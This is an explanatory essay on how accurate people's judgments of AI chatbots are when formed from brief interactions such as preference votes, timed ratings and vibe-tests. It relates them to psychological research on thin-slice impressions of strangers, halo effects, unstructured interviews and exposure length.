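# How Reliable Are Human Judgments of AI Formed from Very Short Interactions?

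## Short-interaction judgments and what makes one accurate

A short-interaction judgment of an AI system is an opinion someone forms of it after seeing very little of its behaviour, such as one answer or a few minutes of chat. People form these opinions whenever they try a new chatbot, and companies and researchers collect them in bulk to rank and train models. Whether they are accurate enough for these uses is partly an old question, because psychologists have long studied how well people judge a stranger from a *thin slice*, a short sample of behaviour. Murphy and Hall (2021), in *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, note that thin slices have no fixed maximum length but typically last under five minutes.

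In one such slice, a woman opens a chat with a model she has never used and asks whether a tenant may take the cost of a repair out of the rent. The model explains the rule in clean paragraphs and adds that the law varies from place to place. She then pastes in a letter to her landlord and asks for a better version, which the model writes. When she asks what was wrong with the original, it replies that her second paragraph sounded angry. After these three exchanges, which take three minutes, she tells a friend that the model is smart and honest.

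That verdict is almost entirely a prediction. By "smart" she means that the next answer will be right too, even if the question is harder or is about tax instead of tenancy. "Honest" predicts more. It means that the model will admit when it doesn't know, that it won't invent a court case to support her, and that if she one day lets it manage her email, it will accurately report what it did. Each prediction could in principle be checked, but she saw almost none of the relevant behaviour in those three minutes.

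### Where people judge AI this quickly

People judge AI from thin slices of its behaviour in at least five settings. These settings differ in *exposure length*, the amount of behaviour the judge has seen, measured in seconds, minutes, messages or answers.

The *preference vote* probably involves the least interaction. A visitor to a public comparison site types a prompt, reads two unlabelled answers side by side and picks the better one. Usually those answers are all the visitor has seen of either model. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, reports that 17.76% of prompts belonged to conversations of several turns and about 70% of votes were the first in their session. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that voters on the French site Compar:IA had sent a single message in 88.7% of 137,113 comparisons.

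Companies also pay people to rate answers, and these raters may work against a timer. One woman who rated Google's Gemini for GlobalLogic told the Guardian that her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. This is one worker's account, but all ten raters in the Guardian's report complained of tightening deadlines. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), on casilli.fr, reproduces the report.

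In a Turing test, the judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) gave judges five minutes, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* mentions a replication with fifteen. Judges type to both partners at once, so they have less than the full time for each conversation. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) reports a median of about eight messages per conversation in the five-minute test, roughly four from each side.

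Experts are given more time, but they don't always use it. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to assess legal work written by a language model and suggested a limit of 20 minutes per assessment. The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to choose between two documents and 4.73 minutes to score one against a list of criteria. The design of *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) requires experts to spend only ten seconds on a pair of medical answers for their rating to count. Expert review can also take much longer. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, each comparison took over an hour on average. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) puts the review time in that test at 109 minutes, compared with 404 minutes for an expert to do the task from scratch, which may partly explain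 why few evaluators pay for such careful review.

Users also judge models through an informal first try, which they call vibe-testing. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, mostly technical people who use AI daily, and found that 82% had vibe-tested a model. They mostly tried tasks from their own work and compared answers side by side; 92% looked for correctness and 59% for clarity. The teams building AI products in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) also started from "vibe checks", and one practitioner conceded that even a more systematic scoring scheme came down to vibes.

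It is harder to estimate how long a first try lasts, since some people test a model for weeks, but logs of ordinary chats give a rough idea. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of 142,808 conversations that users had made public, has a median of two turns, compared with one in older public collections. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports a median of one exchange for Perplexity and three each for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, so the woman with the landlord is a fairly typical user.

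### Accuracy, agreement and chance

Checking whether her verdict is right requires a measure of the truth that doesn't come from her, called the *criterion*. For the model's answer about rent, the criterion could be the text of the tenancy law. *Accuracy* is how closely judgments match the criterion.

Good criteria for judging accuracy are scarce. A Turing test has a perfect criterion for humanness, since the experimenter knows who the human is, but it doesn't show whether the machine is clever. Ben Bergen, one of the test's two designers, told UC San Diego that it increasingly measures "humanlikeness". No single measure is enough for a trait such as honesty. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* explains that personality psychologists who take what they call a realistic approach assume that a true answer exists and that they need several imperfect criteria to get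 close to it.

*Agreement* is how closely judges match one another, whether or not they are right. In the textbook chapter *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* (W. W. Norton), the psychologist David Funder treats agreement as one piece of evidence for accuracy, alongside the prediction of behaviour. If you, your parents and your friends all call you conscientious, you probably are. That inference relies on your parents and friends having seen you in different places, so it is much weaker when all the judges have read the same page of text.

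Suppose five raters read the same three-minute chat, in which the model makes ten factual claims, and each rater estimates how many are correct. A researcher then looks up all ten and finds that four are correct.

| Rater | Estimate of correct claims | Criterion | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 9 | 4 | 5 |

The raters' estimates differ by at most one claim, but none comes within three claims of the correct number. Anyone who saw only the estimates would call the panel reliable. Funder notes that people judging others on first impressions can agree while being largely wrong because they share the same stereotypes. Raters of AI answers could similarly share a tendency to overrate confident prose.

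A score also has to be compared with the *chance level*, the score a rater would get by guessing. The chance level is 50% when there are two equally likely options, but it changes when the options are not equally likely. If nine answers in ten are correct, a rater who approves every answer scores 90% without reading any of them.

Yang and colleagues instructed the model to write each document at three levels of quality, and used those levels as the criterion. The lawyers preferred the higher-level document 66.9% of the time, against a chance level of 50%. Their agreement with each other was similar, with each lawyer's choice matching the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. Only the 66.9% measures accuracy, and it depends on the assumption that a model told to write excellent work writes better work.

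### The lens model

The standard account of how a judge infers a trait from a few lines of text comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. His *lens model* has three parts: the trait, which nobody can observe directly; the *cues*, which are the observable features from which the judge infers the trait; and the resulting judgment. In the chat about the landlord, the cues include the clean paragraphs, the remark that the law varies, and the criticism of her letter.

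Researchers usually quantify the model with correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Cue validity* is the correlation between a cue and the criterion. *Cue utilisation* is the correlation between the cue and the judgments. The judge's accuracy is the correlation between the judgments and the criterion. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, calls this "achievement".

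A hypothetical case shows how these combine. Suppose that across many answers, polish correlates 0.2 with correctness, and a reader's ratings correlate 0.9 with polish. If polish is the only thing connecting the ratings to the truth, the reader's accuracy is the product of the two correlations, 0.18. Funder's chapter gives a rule for converting correlations into rates of correct judgments. With an even split between high and low, a correlation of 0.30 means 65 correct judgments in 100. By the same rule, 0.18 means 59, compared with 50 from guessing. The same answer may also contain an excellent cue, such as whether the statute it cites exists, but if the reader never looks the statute up, that cue has zero utilisation and adds nothing to accuracy.

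*Represented but misread* (2026) separates two possible causes of a poor judgment. Either the material contains no valid cues, or it contains some and the judge ignores or misuses them. Training the judge helps only in the second case. The ideal cue is *diagnostic*, meaning that it differs between those who have the trait and those who lack it.

It can be hard to tell whether a cue is diagnostic, even after the fact. In the lawyers' study, the better documents were also longer. Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the weaker documents to reverse the difference in length, and collected 300 matched comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' original advantage over chance was associated with length, assuming that extra length helps a good document as much as brevity hurts it. The lawyers clearly used length as a cue, but how valid a cue it is remains an open question. They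 were not necessarily fooled, because careful legal work covers edge cases and so tends to be long.

### Four steps from trait to verdict

Funder's *Realistic Accuracy Model* recasts the lens model as a sequence of four steps. For a judgment to be accurate, the target must do something relevant to the trait, the behaviour must be available to the judge, the judge must detect it, and the judge must use it correctly. In his example of courage, someone has to run into a burning building, and you have to be on that street, see it happen, and attribute it to bravery rather than, say, drunkenness. If each step succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed about 24% of the time.

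The woman's verdict is weak from the start because her question about rent was easy. A mediocre model would probably have handled it, so the answer was hardly *relevant* to intelligence. Funder notes that extraverts and introverts act differently at a party, while almost everyone just sits there on a bus. Easy questions similarly do little to distinguish one chatbot from another. Her evidence about honesty was slightly better, because when she asked what was wrong with her letter, the model could have flattered her but criticised her instead. Still, she had asked for criticism, and little was at stake.

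*Availability* is a bigger obstacle than it looks. She could see the whole chat, but she couldn't see the tenancy law, and without access to the facts she could not have recognized even a flat lie. She also couldn't see how the model would have answered if she had asked the same thing twice. Text itself limits the evidence. *Consistency in personality trait judgments across online chatting and offline conversation* found that people judging other people generally drew on fewer cues in online chat than in live conversation.

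Suppose instead that the model's reply gave a notice period of 14 days in one paragraph and 30 in another. The evidence was in front of her, but she may not have *detected* it in three minutes while thinking about her landlord. The timers and medians above matter most for detection, because a lawyer who picks between two documents in under two minutes is unlikely to have checked every clause.

The last step is *use*. She did notice the remark that the law varies from place to place, and took it as candour. It might be, but the model might also attach that phrase to every legal answer, whether its information is solid or not, in which case the phrase has no bearing on honesty. Hedging is a sign of candour only if the model hedges more often when its information is weak, and three exchanges can't show whether it does.

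According to the W. W. Norton chapter, most advice on judging better is about this last step. But a judge can also act on the earlier steps by drawing out the behaviour she wants to see. The chatbot user has an advantage over someone watching a video clip of a stranger, because she chooses the questions. She could have asked about something difficult in her own line of work, where she would recognise a mistake. The vibe-testers who bring tasks from their own jobs already do this, and it is probably the best feature of an otherwise casual method. Such questions help much more with judging whether a chatbot is smart than whether it is honest.

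### Three questions inside one verdict

Part of the trouble is that "smart and honest" answers several questions at once, and each needs its own criterion.

Someone with the statute and half an hour can settle whether an answer to a legal question was good. Preference votes and paid ratings are judgments of this kind. A short interaction doesn't in itself make them less accurate, because the judge only has to evaluate the answer. Their accuracy is limited by the judge's time and knowledge.

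Whether a system is generally good at a kind of task depends on its success rate over many such tasks, and one chat is a small sample. A model that gets 95% of such questions right will answer three in a row correctly about 86% of the time, compared with about 22% for a model that gets only 60% right. Three good answers are therefore some evidence for the better model, by a ratio of roughly four to one, provided that the user can tell that the answers are good. The judgment also depends on which tasks and users it is meant to cover. When Itzhak and colleagues rewrote standard coding problems to suit particular kinds of user, and had language models judge the answers from that user's point of view, the preferred model changed in several match-ups. Conversation length can matter as well. LMArena found that the scores of all Gemini models fell when it included votes from later in a session,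 while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose. This may be partly because the later rounds continue from text that other models wrote.

*What is the system disposed to do when nobody is watching?* Much of what people mean by "honest" concerns this question. The woman could not answer it by chatting longer and collecting a larger sample, because a person typing questions into a chat window is a sign that someone will check the answers. The criterion would have to come from records of what the system does when it has no such sign.

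## What brief impressions of people get right and wrong

Psychologists have checked quick judgments of strangers against independent criteria since at least the 1930s. On average, the judgments beat chance by a useful margin. Their accuracy depends on the judge, the trait and the criterion, and nearly all judges tend to make some of the same mistakes.

### What the 1992 meta-analysis found

The standard estimate comes from a meta-analysis, *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992), which pooled 38 independent results from 44 studies. In each study, judges saw or heard at most five minutes of a person and then rated that person. Researchers compared the ratings with a criterion, such as whether someone was lying, whether a patient had depression, or what a supervisor thought of a therapist. The meta-analysis excluded studies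 that relied on people's descriptions of themselves. The correlation between ratings and criterion averaged 0.39 and was positive in all 38 results.

The rule used earlier to convert correlations into rates of correct judgments is the *binomial effect-size display*, which Rosenthal and Rubin published in 1982. By that rule, a correlation of 0.39 corresponds to about 70 correct judgments in 100 when half of the people have the trait. Ambady and Rosenthal also give this figure, but they misleadingly compare it with an accuracy of about 30% without a thin slice. The 30% is the judges' error rate, and someone guessing without a slice would be right half of the time.

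The results also ranged widely, from 0.10 to 0.87. The median was 0.30, or 65 correct in 100, and a few very strong results pulled the average up. Judges who had only a written transcript averaged 0.29, while those who saw the face and body but heard no speech averaged 0.54. The results varied so much that even this gap could be due to chance.

Longer observation brought no gain that Ambady and Rosenthal could detect.

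| Total time observed | Number of results | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | 7 | 0.33 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 7 | 0.44 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 16 | 0.39 |
| 2 to 3 minutes | 1 | 0.24 |
| 3 to 4 minutes | 3 | 0.39 |
| 4 to 5 minutes | 4 | 0.45 |

They concluded that half a minute may be as good as five minutes. But each row of the table contains different studies, and some judgments may be easier than others. In one study in the top row, judges rated the facial expressions of television newscasters, and the criterion was how the viewers voted. The row for one to two minutes includes the study with the highest correlation, 0.87, in which the criterion was depression in patients. Depression may be easier to see than an influence on voters, and if so, differences in difficulty could hide an effect of length. Among the 11 clinical results, the average correlation rises from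 0.16 for under 30 seconds to 0.47 for four to five minutes, though there is only one result at each end. Isolating the effect of length requires showing the same people for different amounts of time, which the same two psychologists tried a year later with teachers.

### Teachers in silent clips

In *Half a Minute*, Ambady and Rosenthal (1993) took three silent ten-second clips from videotapes of each of 13 graduate students teaching university classes. Nine undergraduates, all women, rated the teacher in every clip on 15 qualities, such as confidence, warmth, competence and honesty. Their combined ratings correlated 0.76 with the ratings the teachers' own students gave at the end of the semester.

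Good looks did not explain this. Two other judges rated each teacher's attractiveness from a still picture, and controlling for it lowered the correlation only to 0.74. Fidgeting may explain part of it. Teachers who fidgeted with their hands got much lower ratings from their students (a correlation of -0.70) and somewhat lower ones from the strangers (-0.39). The strangers seem to have put more weight on frowning. But with a dozen such behaviours and only 13 teachers, some of these correlations are probably due to chance.

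The small sample also makes the main figure very uncertain. With 13 people, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.76 runs from about 0.36 to 0.92. The university's teaching centre had also chosen the tapes to cover a fairly wide range of student ratings, and teachers who differ a lot are easier to rank. A repeat compared impressions of 13 high-school teachers with their principal's ratings and found a correlation of 0.68, even though the principal rated all of them 4 or 5 out of 5. When the researchers cut the clips to five or two seconds, the correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.71, but there were too few teachers to tell whether length made a difference.

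The 0.76 is also the accuracy of nine judges' averaged ratings. Averaging cancels out quirks that only one judge has, such as a dislike of beards, and keeps what the judges have in common. Ambady and Rosenthal report the *reliability* of the ratings, an estimate of how closely they would match ratings from a similar set of judges, as 0.85 for the nine together and only 0.36 for one judge alone. Multiplying 0.76 by the square root of 0.36/0.85 gives an estimated accuracy of about 0.50 for a single judge, or 75 correct judgments in 100 instead of 88. Someone forming an impression alone should expect accuracy closer to the lower figure. The 1992 average also comes from groups of judges, with a median of 37 per study.

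Ratings of how honest the teachers looked correlated only 0.32 with the students' evaluations, compared with 0.82 for "confident" and 0.84 for "optimistic". Looking honest therefore had less to do with being a popular teacher. Nobody measured the teachers' actual honesty, so we can't tell whether the judges were bad at spotting it. The women who judged them also hardly agreed on who looked honest, as the reliability of one judge's honesty rating was 0.15.

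### Whether the clips predicted learning

The teacher studies compared strangers' ratings with student evaluations, which are also impressions. The students had watched the same gestures for a whole semester, and if students and strangers both like confident people, the correlation of 0.76 may show little more than a shared taste. Ambady and Rosenthal grant that how much students learned might be the best criterion, but say that such data are very hard to get. They defend student evaluations by citing research in which the evaluations correlated with learning.

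Begrich, Fauth and Kunter (2020), in *Who sees the most?*, compared brief impressions of teaching with pupils' test scores. Pupils in 23 German primary-school classes took a test before and after a standard set of lessons on floating and sinking. The researchers showed 30 seconds of video from each class, made up of three randomly chosen clips, to nine university students, nine pupils aged 13 to 15 and nine experts on teaching. Each of the three groups rated three things: how well the teacher got the class thinking, kept order and supported the pupils. Eight of the nine resulting sets of ratings predicted how well a class did on the final test, even after the researchers adjusted for the pupils' earlier knowledge, intelligence and scientific literacy. The experts' ratings of classroom order were the best predictor, accounting for an estimated 42% of the differences between classes.

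Judgments based on thin slices can predict learning, although the estimates are rough. Begrich and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction and therefore require weaker evidence for an effect in that direction. The university students' rating of how well the teacher got the class thinking had a coefficient of 0.37 with a standard error of 0.21, which would not have been significant in the more common two-tailed test.

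*Do we know a successful teacher when we see one?* (2011) reports three experiments in which judges rated teachers, and the researchers already knew how well each teacher raised pupils' achievement. The judges agreed closely about who was good, but they had little ability to identify the effective teachers.

Another question is whether student evaluations are just first impressions that never wore off. *No Second Chance to Make a First Impression* gives two possible explanations for the link between first impressions and later evaluations. A first impression may colour how students experience every later lesson, or it may be good evidence of how well the instructor teaches. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations in real classes, so they scripted their own. Each participant watched an instructor make a good or bad first impression and then give a good or bad lecture, according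 to the University of Michigan's *Good first impression of teachers matter less than lesson quality*. Lecture quality strongly affected both the participants' quiz results and their evaluations.

That partly supports the criterion in the 1993 study, since people evidently update their opinion of a teacher when the teaching is poor. But the lecture was bad partly because of its delivery. The instructor stumbled and lost track of the slides, which a stranger could have noticed in a ten-second clip. Half a minute of a lesson probably reveals a few things that matter for learning, especially whether the class is under control, but it is much less clear that judges can distinguish those things from a confident manner.

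### Which traits are easy to read

Strangers judge some traits much better than others. *General trust impedes perception of self-reported primary psychopathy in thin slices* (Manson, Gervais and Bryant, 2018) cites research that ranks extraversion as the easiest of the five main personality traits for a stranger to judge, followed by conscientiousness and agreeableness. Strangers judge emotional stability less well, according to the studies that Ambady and Rosenthal reviewed in 1992. These rankings mostly come from comparing strangers' judgments with people's descriptions of themselves, which is a weaker test than comparing them with a record of behaviour.

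Funder's four steps help to explain the order. Extraversion passes all four easily. Almost any conversation lets people talk a lot or a little, so the relevant behaviour occurs, and because it happens out loud, it is available to the judge and hard to miss. Talkativeness usually means that someone is outgoing, so the judge is likely to use it correctly. Emotional stability often fails at the second step, availability, because someone who lies awake worrying may chat calmly for five minutes.

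The evidence on agreeableness is mixed. It comes third in the ranking that Manson and colleagues cite. But Begrich and colleagues, summarising a 2007 study, don't include it among the traits that strangers could judge from five seconds of behaviour, which were extraversion, conscientiousness, intelligence and negative affect (a tendency towards bad moods). Agreeableness is likely to be hard to judge from small talk because a kind person and a selfish one will both smile at a stranger. The difference between them only shows when being kind requires a sacrifice, which small talk rarely involves. The judge may therefore never see the relevant behaviour, and may rely on ordinary politeness instead.

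Intelligence is a surprising entry on that list. In 1992 Ambady and Rosenthal expected thin slices to work best for traits that are easy to observe and that involve feelings or dealings with other people, such as warmth, anxiety and dominance. They thought intelligence and persistence would probably be harder to judge. But Begrich and colleagues also describe a 2004 study in which strangers' ratings of intelligence correlated 0.41 and 0.53 with two standard intelligence tests. The clips lasted about four minutes and showed people engaged in various activities. The range of activities probably helped with the first step, relevance, since some activities require more thought than others.

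### Stereotypes, halos and charm

When a slice contains little relevant behaviour, people still form an impression, and different people often form the same one. Faces are the clearest case. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* (Klusmann, Knorr and Hampe, 2022) summarises research in which people judged strangers from photographs. People form an impression of a face in a single glance, and looking for longer than a fifth of a second hardly changes it. Most of these impressions depend on how trustworthy and dominant the face looks. Judges agree closely with each other, but their ratings correlate less well with objective measures of the traits.

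In one study, people rated photographs of university students. They expected the better-looking students to be more intelligent and to get better marks, but attractiveness had no reliable connection with actual academic performance. How conscientious a student looked did have some connection with performance, and that connection became stronger once the researchers controlled for attractiveness.

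The students in that study were showing a *halo effect*, in which a general impression of someone affects judgments of their specific qualities. Begrich and colleagues may have found another example. The university students' ratings of the three aspects of teaching correlated between 0.72 and 0.83, as if the students were mostly rating whether the teacher seemed good. Trained observers who watched the same teachers' full lessons distinguished more between the three aspects. Their ratings correlated only 0.28 to 0.67, which suggests that the students' high correlations didn't arise only because good teachers are good at everything.

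A halo can make specific ratings more accurate if the general impression is right, as Klusmann and colleagues point out. They had raters at a medical school in Hamburg record a first impression of each of 196 applicants within 30 seconds of the applicant entering the room. The raters then watched a five-minute task, such as a role play with a demanding patient, and scored the performance. First impressions correlated 0.49 with performance scores. Both weakly predicted marks in two practical communication exams eighteen months later, and combining them predicted the marks no better than using either alone.

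The five-minute task may still have been useful. Only admitted applicants could sit the exams, and the school had selected them partly on their task scores. This removed the weakest performers, which left smaller differences in exam performance for the scores to predict. The raters may also have scored something other than the task. Klusmann and colleagues suggest that raters often mix the instructions with their own judgment of whether the person would fit the role of a doctor.

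Other shared impressions have no visible basis. Manson and colleagues showed 90-second videos of three strangers making small talk to 108 students in Los Angeles and asked how psychopathic each stranger seemed. The judges rated the White students in the videos as more psychopathic than the others, whether the sound was normal, muffled or off. But the two groups of strangers did not differ significantly in their answers to a questionnaire about themselves.

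That study mainly tested whether people can detect *primary psychopathy*, a mixture of callousness and manipulation that sometimes comes with glib charm. Unlike most traits, it might make itself harder to detect. The study compared judges' ratings with the answers that the 105 people in the videos had given to items such as "I enjoy manipulating other people's feelings". The ratings were related to those answers only when the judges could hear what people said, and then only weakly (the coefficient was 0.10, roughly equivalent to 55 correct judgments in 100). The judges seem to have missed at least one valid cue, because people who scored high on primary psychopathy had tended to take up a larger share of the conversation. That was probably noticeable even with muffled sound, yet ratings of the muffled videos were unrelated to the scores.

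Trusting judges, those who agreed with statements such as "Most people are basically honest", made larger errors about the people who scored high on psychopathy. This may be because they gave lower psychopathy ratings in general, not because they were worse at telling who is dangerous. A judge who rates everyone lower will be furthest off about the people who score highest, even if she ranks people as well as other judges do. The researchers had not planned this test and added it at a reviewer's suggestion. More empathetic judges were no more accurate, and they did slightly worse when the video was silent.

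There is stronger evidence that unpleasant people can make a good first impression. Klusmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which strangers watched short videos of people introducing themselves and particularly liked the narcissists. Neat clothes, charming expressions, confident movements and jokes explained the narcissists' appeal, which persisted with the sound off. Entitlement and a tendency to exploit others were the aspects of narcissism most closely linked to being liked. A judge who treats charm as a sign of good character will therefore do worse than chance with these people, at least in the short run.

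### Why talking to someone can make a prediction worse

In most of these studies the judges only watched. Job interviews rely on the idea that someone who can ask questions should judge better, and Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) tested this in *Belief in the unstructured interview* with students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each of 76 students interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's average grade for a particular semester. Before predicting, the interviewers also saw the student's previous average, and the researchers told them that it was the best single predictor. Most of the interviewers then predicted the average of a student they had not met, from that student's previous average and some background facts.

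| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| Previous average alone | 0.65 |
| Judge's prediction without an interview | 0.61 |
| Judge's prediction after an interview | 0.31 |

The interview roughly halved the correlation. A judge who had ignored the conversation and copied the previous average would have done much better.

The researchers also tested meaningless answers. Interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, and halfway through, the interviewee secretly began answering yes if the last two words of the question began with letters from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. "Do you study every day?" would get a yes because of the E and the D, and "Do you enjoy your classes?" would get a no. None of these interviews broke down. These interviewers agreed just as strongly as the others that they had learned something valuable,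 averaging 3.31 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.00 for truthful answers to the same kind of question and 3.12 for an ordinary conversation. Their predictions were no worse, correlating 0.42 with the actual grades, compared with 0.20 and 0.29, though these differences could easily be due to chance.

Dana and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy by *dilution*, the tendency of useless information to weaken the influence of useful information. Suppose an interviewer gives equal weight to the previous average, which correlates 0.65 with the outcome, and to her own impression, which correlates with neither the outcome nor the previous average. Her prediction will then correlate with the outcome at 0.65 divided by the square root of two, or 0.46. At that weight, the impression would lower her accuracy unless it had a correlation of at least about 0.27 with the outcome. The real interviewers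 did give weight to something besides the previous average, because their predictions correlated only 0.53 to 0.67 with it.

An interviewer's impression of someone's future grades probably doesn't deserve much weight, because the interviewer can't see how the person studies. Ambady and Rosenthal had already suggested in 1992 that unstructured interviews predict job performance poorly because they don't sample enough of the relevant behaviour. Being free to ask any question doesn't help if that behaviour can't occur during an interview.

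The feeling of having learned something comes from what Dana and colleagues call *sensemaking*, the ability to fit almost any answer into a coherent story. They describe a woman who arrived at a job interview believing she was five minutes early, when the panel thought she was 25 minutes late. Nobody asked about the time. The panel offered her the job, and one interviewer later remarked on how composed she had been. If they had disliked her, they could have called the same behaviour arrogant. An interviewer can also keep asking questions until the answers fit. A wrong early impression may go uncorrected because first impressions tend to resist change, as Vinokic, Begrich and colleagues note in a study of how people rate teaching.

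Interviews may not usually make predictions worse. The first experiment used only seven semesters' grades from five interviewees, so a few unusual grades could have strongly affected the result. In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. Their predictions correlated 0.28 with the actual grades when they had watched an interview and 0.26 when they hadn't, so the interviews neither helped nor hurt. Previous grades also predicted these interviewees' results less well than in the first experiment, with a correlation of 0.37, so there was less useful information for the interviews to dilute. When the researchers combined the two experiments, predictions made with an interview were still less accurate, but the safer conclusion is that the interviews added nothing.

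Impressions from unstructured interviews may predict little about how medical students will perform. In 1979 the Texas legislature made a medical school in Houston admit 50 more applicants late in the admissions season. The school had initially rejected them, largely because of how they came across in unstructured interviews. By the end of their training and another year of practice, they did not differ meaningfully from the other students in drop-out rates, academic or clinical performance, or honours.

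In the second experiment, the researchers also told the viewers that half of the recordings contained random answers and asked them to say which kind they had seen. The viewers were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, but they accepted 19 of the 32 random interviews as genuine. The researchers then described the whole procedure to another 169 students and asked them to rank the kinds of interview by how much each would help them predict accurately. More than half ranked having no interview last, and 57% said they would rather have an interview with random answers than none at all.

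## How accuracy changes with longer exposure to a person

Dana and colleagues' interviewers gained nothing from 20 minutes with each student, but other judgments may well improve with time. Murphy and Hall note that the 1992 meta-analysis tested this imprecisely because it compared different studies. *Accuracy of judging others’ traits and states* (Hall, Andrzejewski and colleagues, 2008) has the same limitation. It collected 109 published results on how well people judge strangers. Among those that scored accuracy as a correlation, exposure ranged from 5 seconds to 45 minutes, and longer exposure was associated with slightly lower accuracy (a correlation of -0.20). The studies also differed in many other ways, so looking longer probably doesn't make people worse judges.

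### Five seconds to five minutes

*A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions* (Carney, Colvin and Hall, 2007), whose five-second results Begrich and colleagues summarise, kept the people and the setting the same while varying the length of exposure. The researchers filmed mixed-sex pairs of students getting acquainted for five minutes, and picked 30 of the students to be judged. Another 334 students each watched ten of the 30, in clips of 5, 20, 45 or 60 seconds or for the full five minutes. After each clip, the judge had three minutes to make 39 ratings.

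The study checked judgments of personality against the average of questionnaire answers from the filmed students, their friends and their parents. It checked judgments of intelligence against a 12-minute test, and judgments of mood against trained coders' ratings. Each figure below is the average accuracy of a single judge, so it is comparable to the 0.50 estimated earlier for one judge of teachers, not the 0.76 for nine judges together.

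| Quality judged | 5 s | 20 s | 45 s | 60 s | 5 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Emotional stability | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Openness to experience | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Intelligence | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
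| Good mood | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Bad mood | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Average of all eight | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

On average, judges are correct about 59 times in 100 after five seconds and about 66 times after five minutes, and more than half of that gain comes within the first 20 seconds. Accuracy improves most for extraversion, from 61 in 100 to about 78. For agreeableness, it rises from roughly chance to about 60. It doesn't improve for intelligence or bad mood.

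The result for bad mood is less impressive than it looks, because the coders who supplied the criterion were also rating videotape of these students. A high score mostly means that untrained viewers saw the same tension or irritation as trained ones, and it doesn't show whether the student was generally gloomy.

Carney and colleagues recommend one minute as the best compromise between accuracy and length. The averages they report support this only modestly, rising from 0.25 at 20 seconds to 0.28 at a minute. The apparent levelling-off after a minute is also uncertain, because only 24 judges saw the full five minutes. Each judge's score is based on ten people, and a rough calculation suggests that for any one trait, a difference of up to about 0.17 between the one-minute and five-minute groups could easily be chance. The largest rise observed was 0.07. The experiment therefore can't rule out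 that four more minutes help a good deal in judging a trait such as emotional stability.

### From half a minute to three hours

Other researchers have varied the length of exposure over different ranges. Ambady, Hallahan and Conner (1999) asked judges to identify people's sexual orientation from clips of one or ten seconds. Fowler, Lilienfeld and Patrick (2009) asked judges to assess psychopathy from clips of criminal offenders. In an online experiment by Krzyzaniak and colleagues (2019), 431 judges watched the same eight people for between 30 seconds and five minutes. Blackman and Funder (1998) showed much longer videos, and Letzring, Wells and Funder (2006) had strangers spend time together in person. The table relies largely on the accounts of these studies by Carney and colleagues and by Murphy and Hall.

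| Study | Trait judged | Lengths compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambady, Hallahan and Conner | Sexual orientation | 1 s and 10 s | Rose from 0.35 to 0.52 |
| Fowler and colleagues | Psychopathy | 5, 10 and 20 s | Best at 5 s on one measure |
| Krzyzaniak and colleagues | Five main personality traits | 30 s, 1, 3 and 5 min | No overall gain; extraversion rose, openness fell |
| Blackman and Funder | 100 personality items | 5–10 min and 25–30 min | Rose from 0.22 to 0.26 |
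| Letzring, Wells and Funder | Personality | 50 min and 3 h | No gain |

These results shouldn't be joined into one curve because they aren't on the same scale. Blackman and Funder compared a judge's description of one person, item by item, with that person's own description. Hall and colleagues point out that a judge scored this way may gain some accuracy just by knowing what people are generally like. Most people describe themselves as more kind than cruel, so a judge who gave the same pleasant description of everybody would score above zero without watching the video. A correlation of 0.26 on that measure can't be called better or worse than Carney and colleagues' 0.31, because the two measure different things.

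Krzyzaniak and colleagues scored two kinds of accuracy separately. For agreeableness, longer clips moved the ratings closer to the profile of an average person, but judges became no better at telling how one person differed from another. Researchers who combined the two scores might have wrongly concluded that the judges were getting to know the people in the videos.

With that caution, the results suggest roughly that accuracy rises quickly for easily visible traits, such as extraversion, and slowly for traits that show only in certain situations, and that after this rise, more exposure of the same kind adds little. The best support for the difference between traits comes from Brown and Bernieri (2017), who compared ratings made before any conversation, after five minutes, and after ten weeks of regular conversations totaling about 30 hours. Accuracy rose for all five main traits, but extraversion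 was the only one for which it rose at least as much in the first five minutes as over the remaining weeks.

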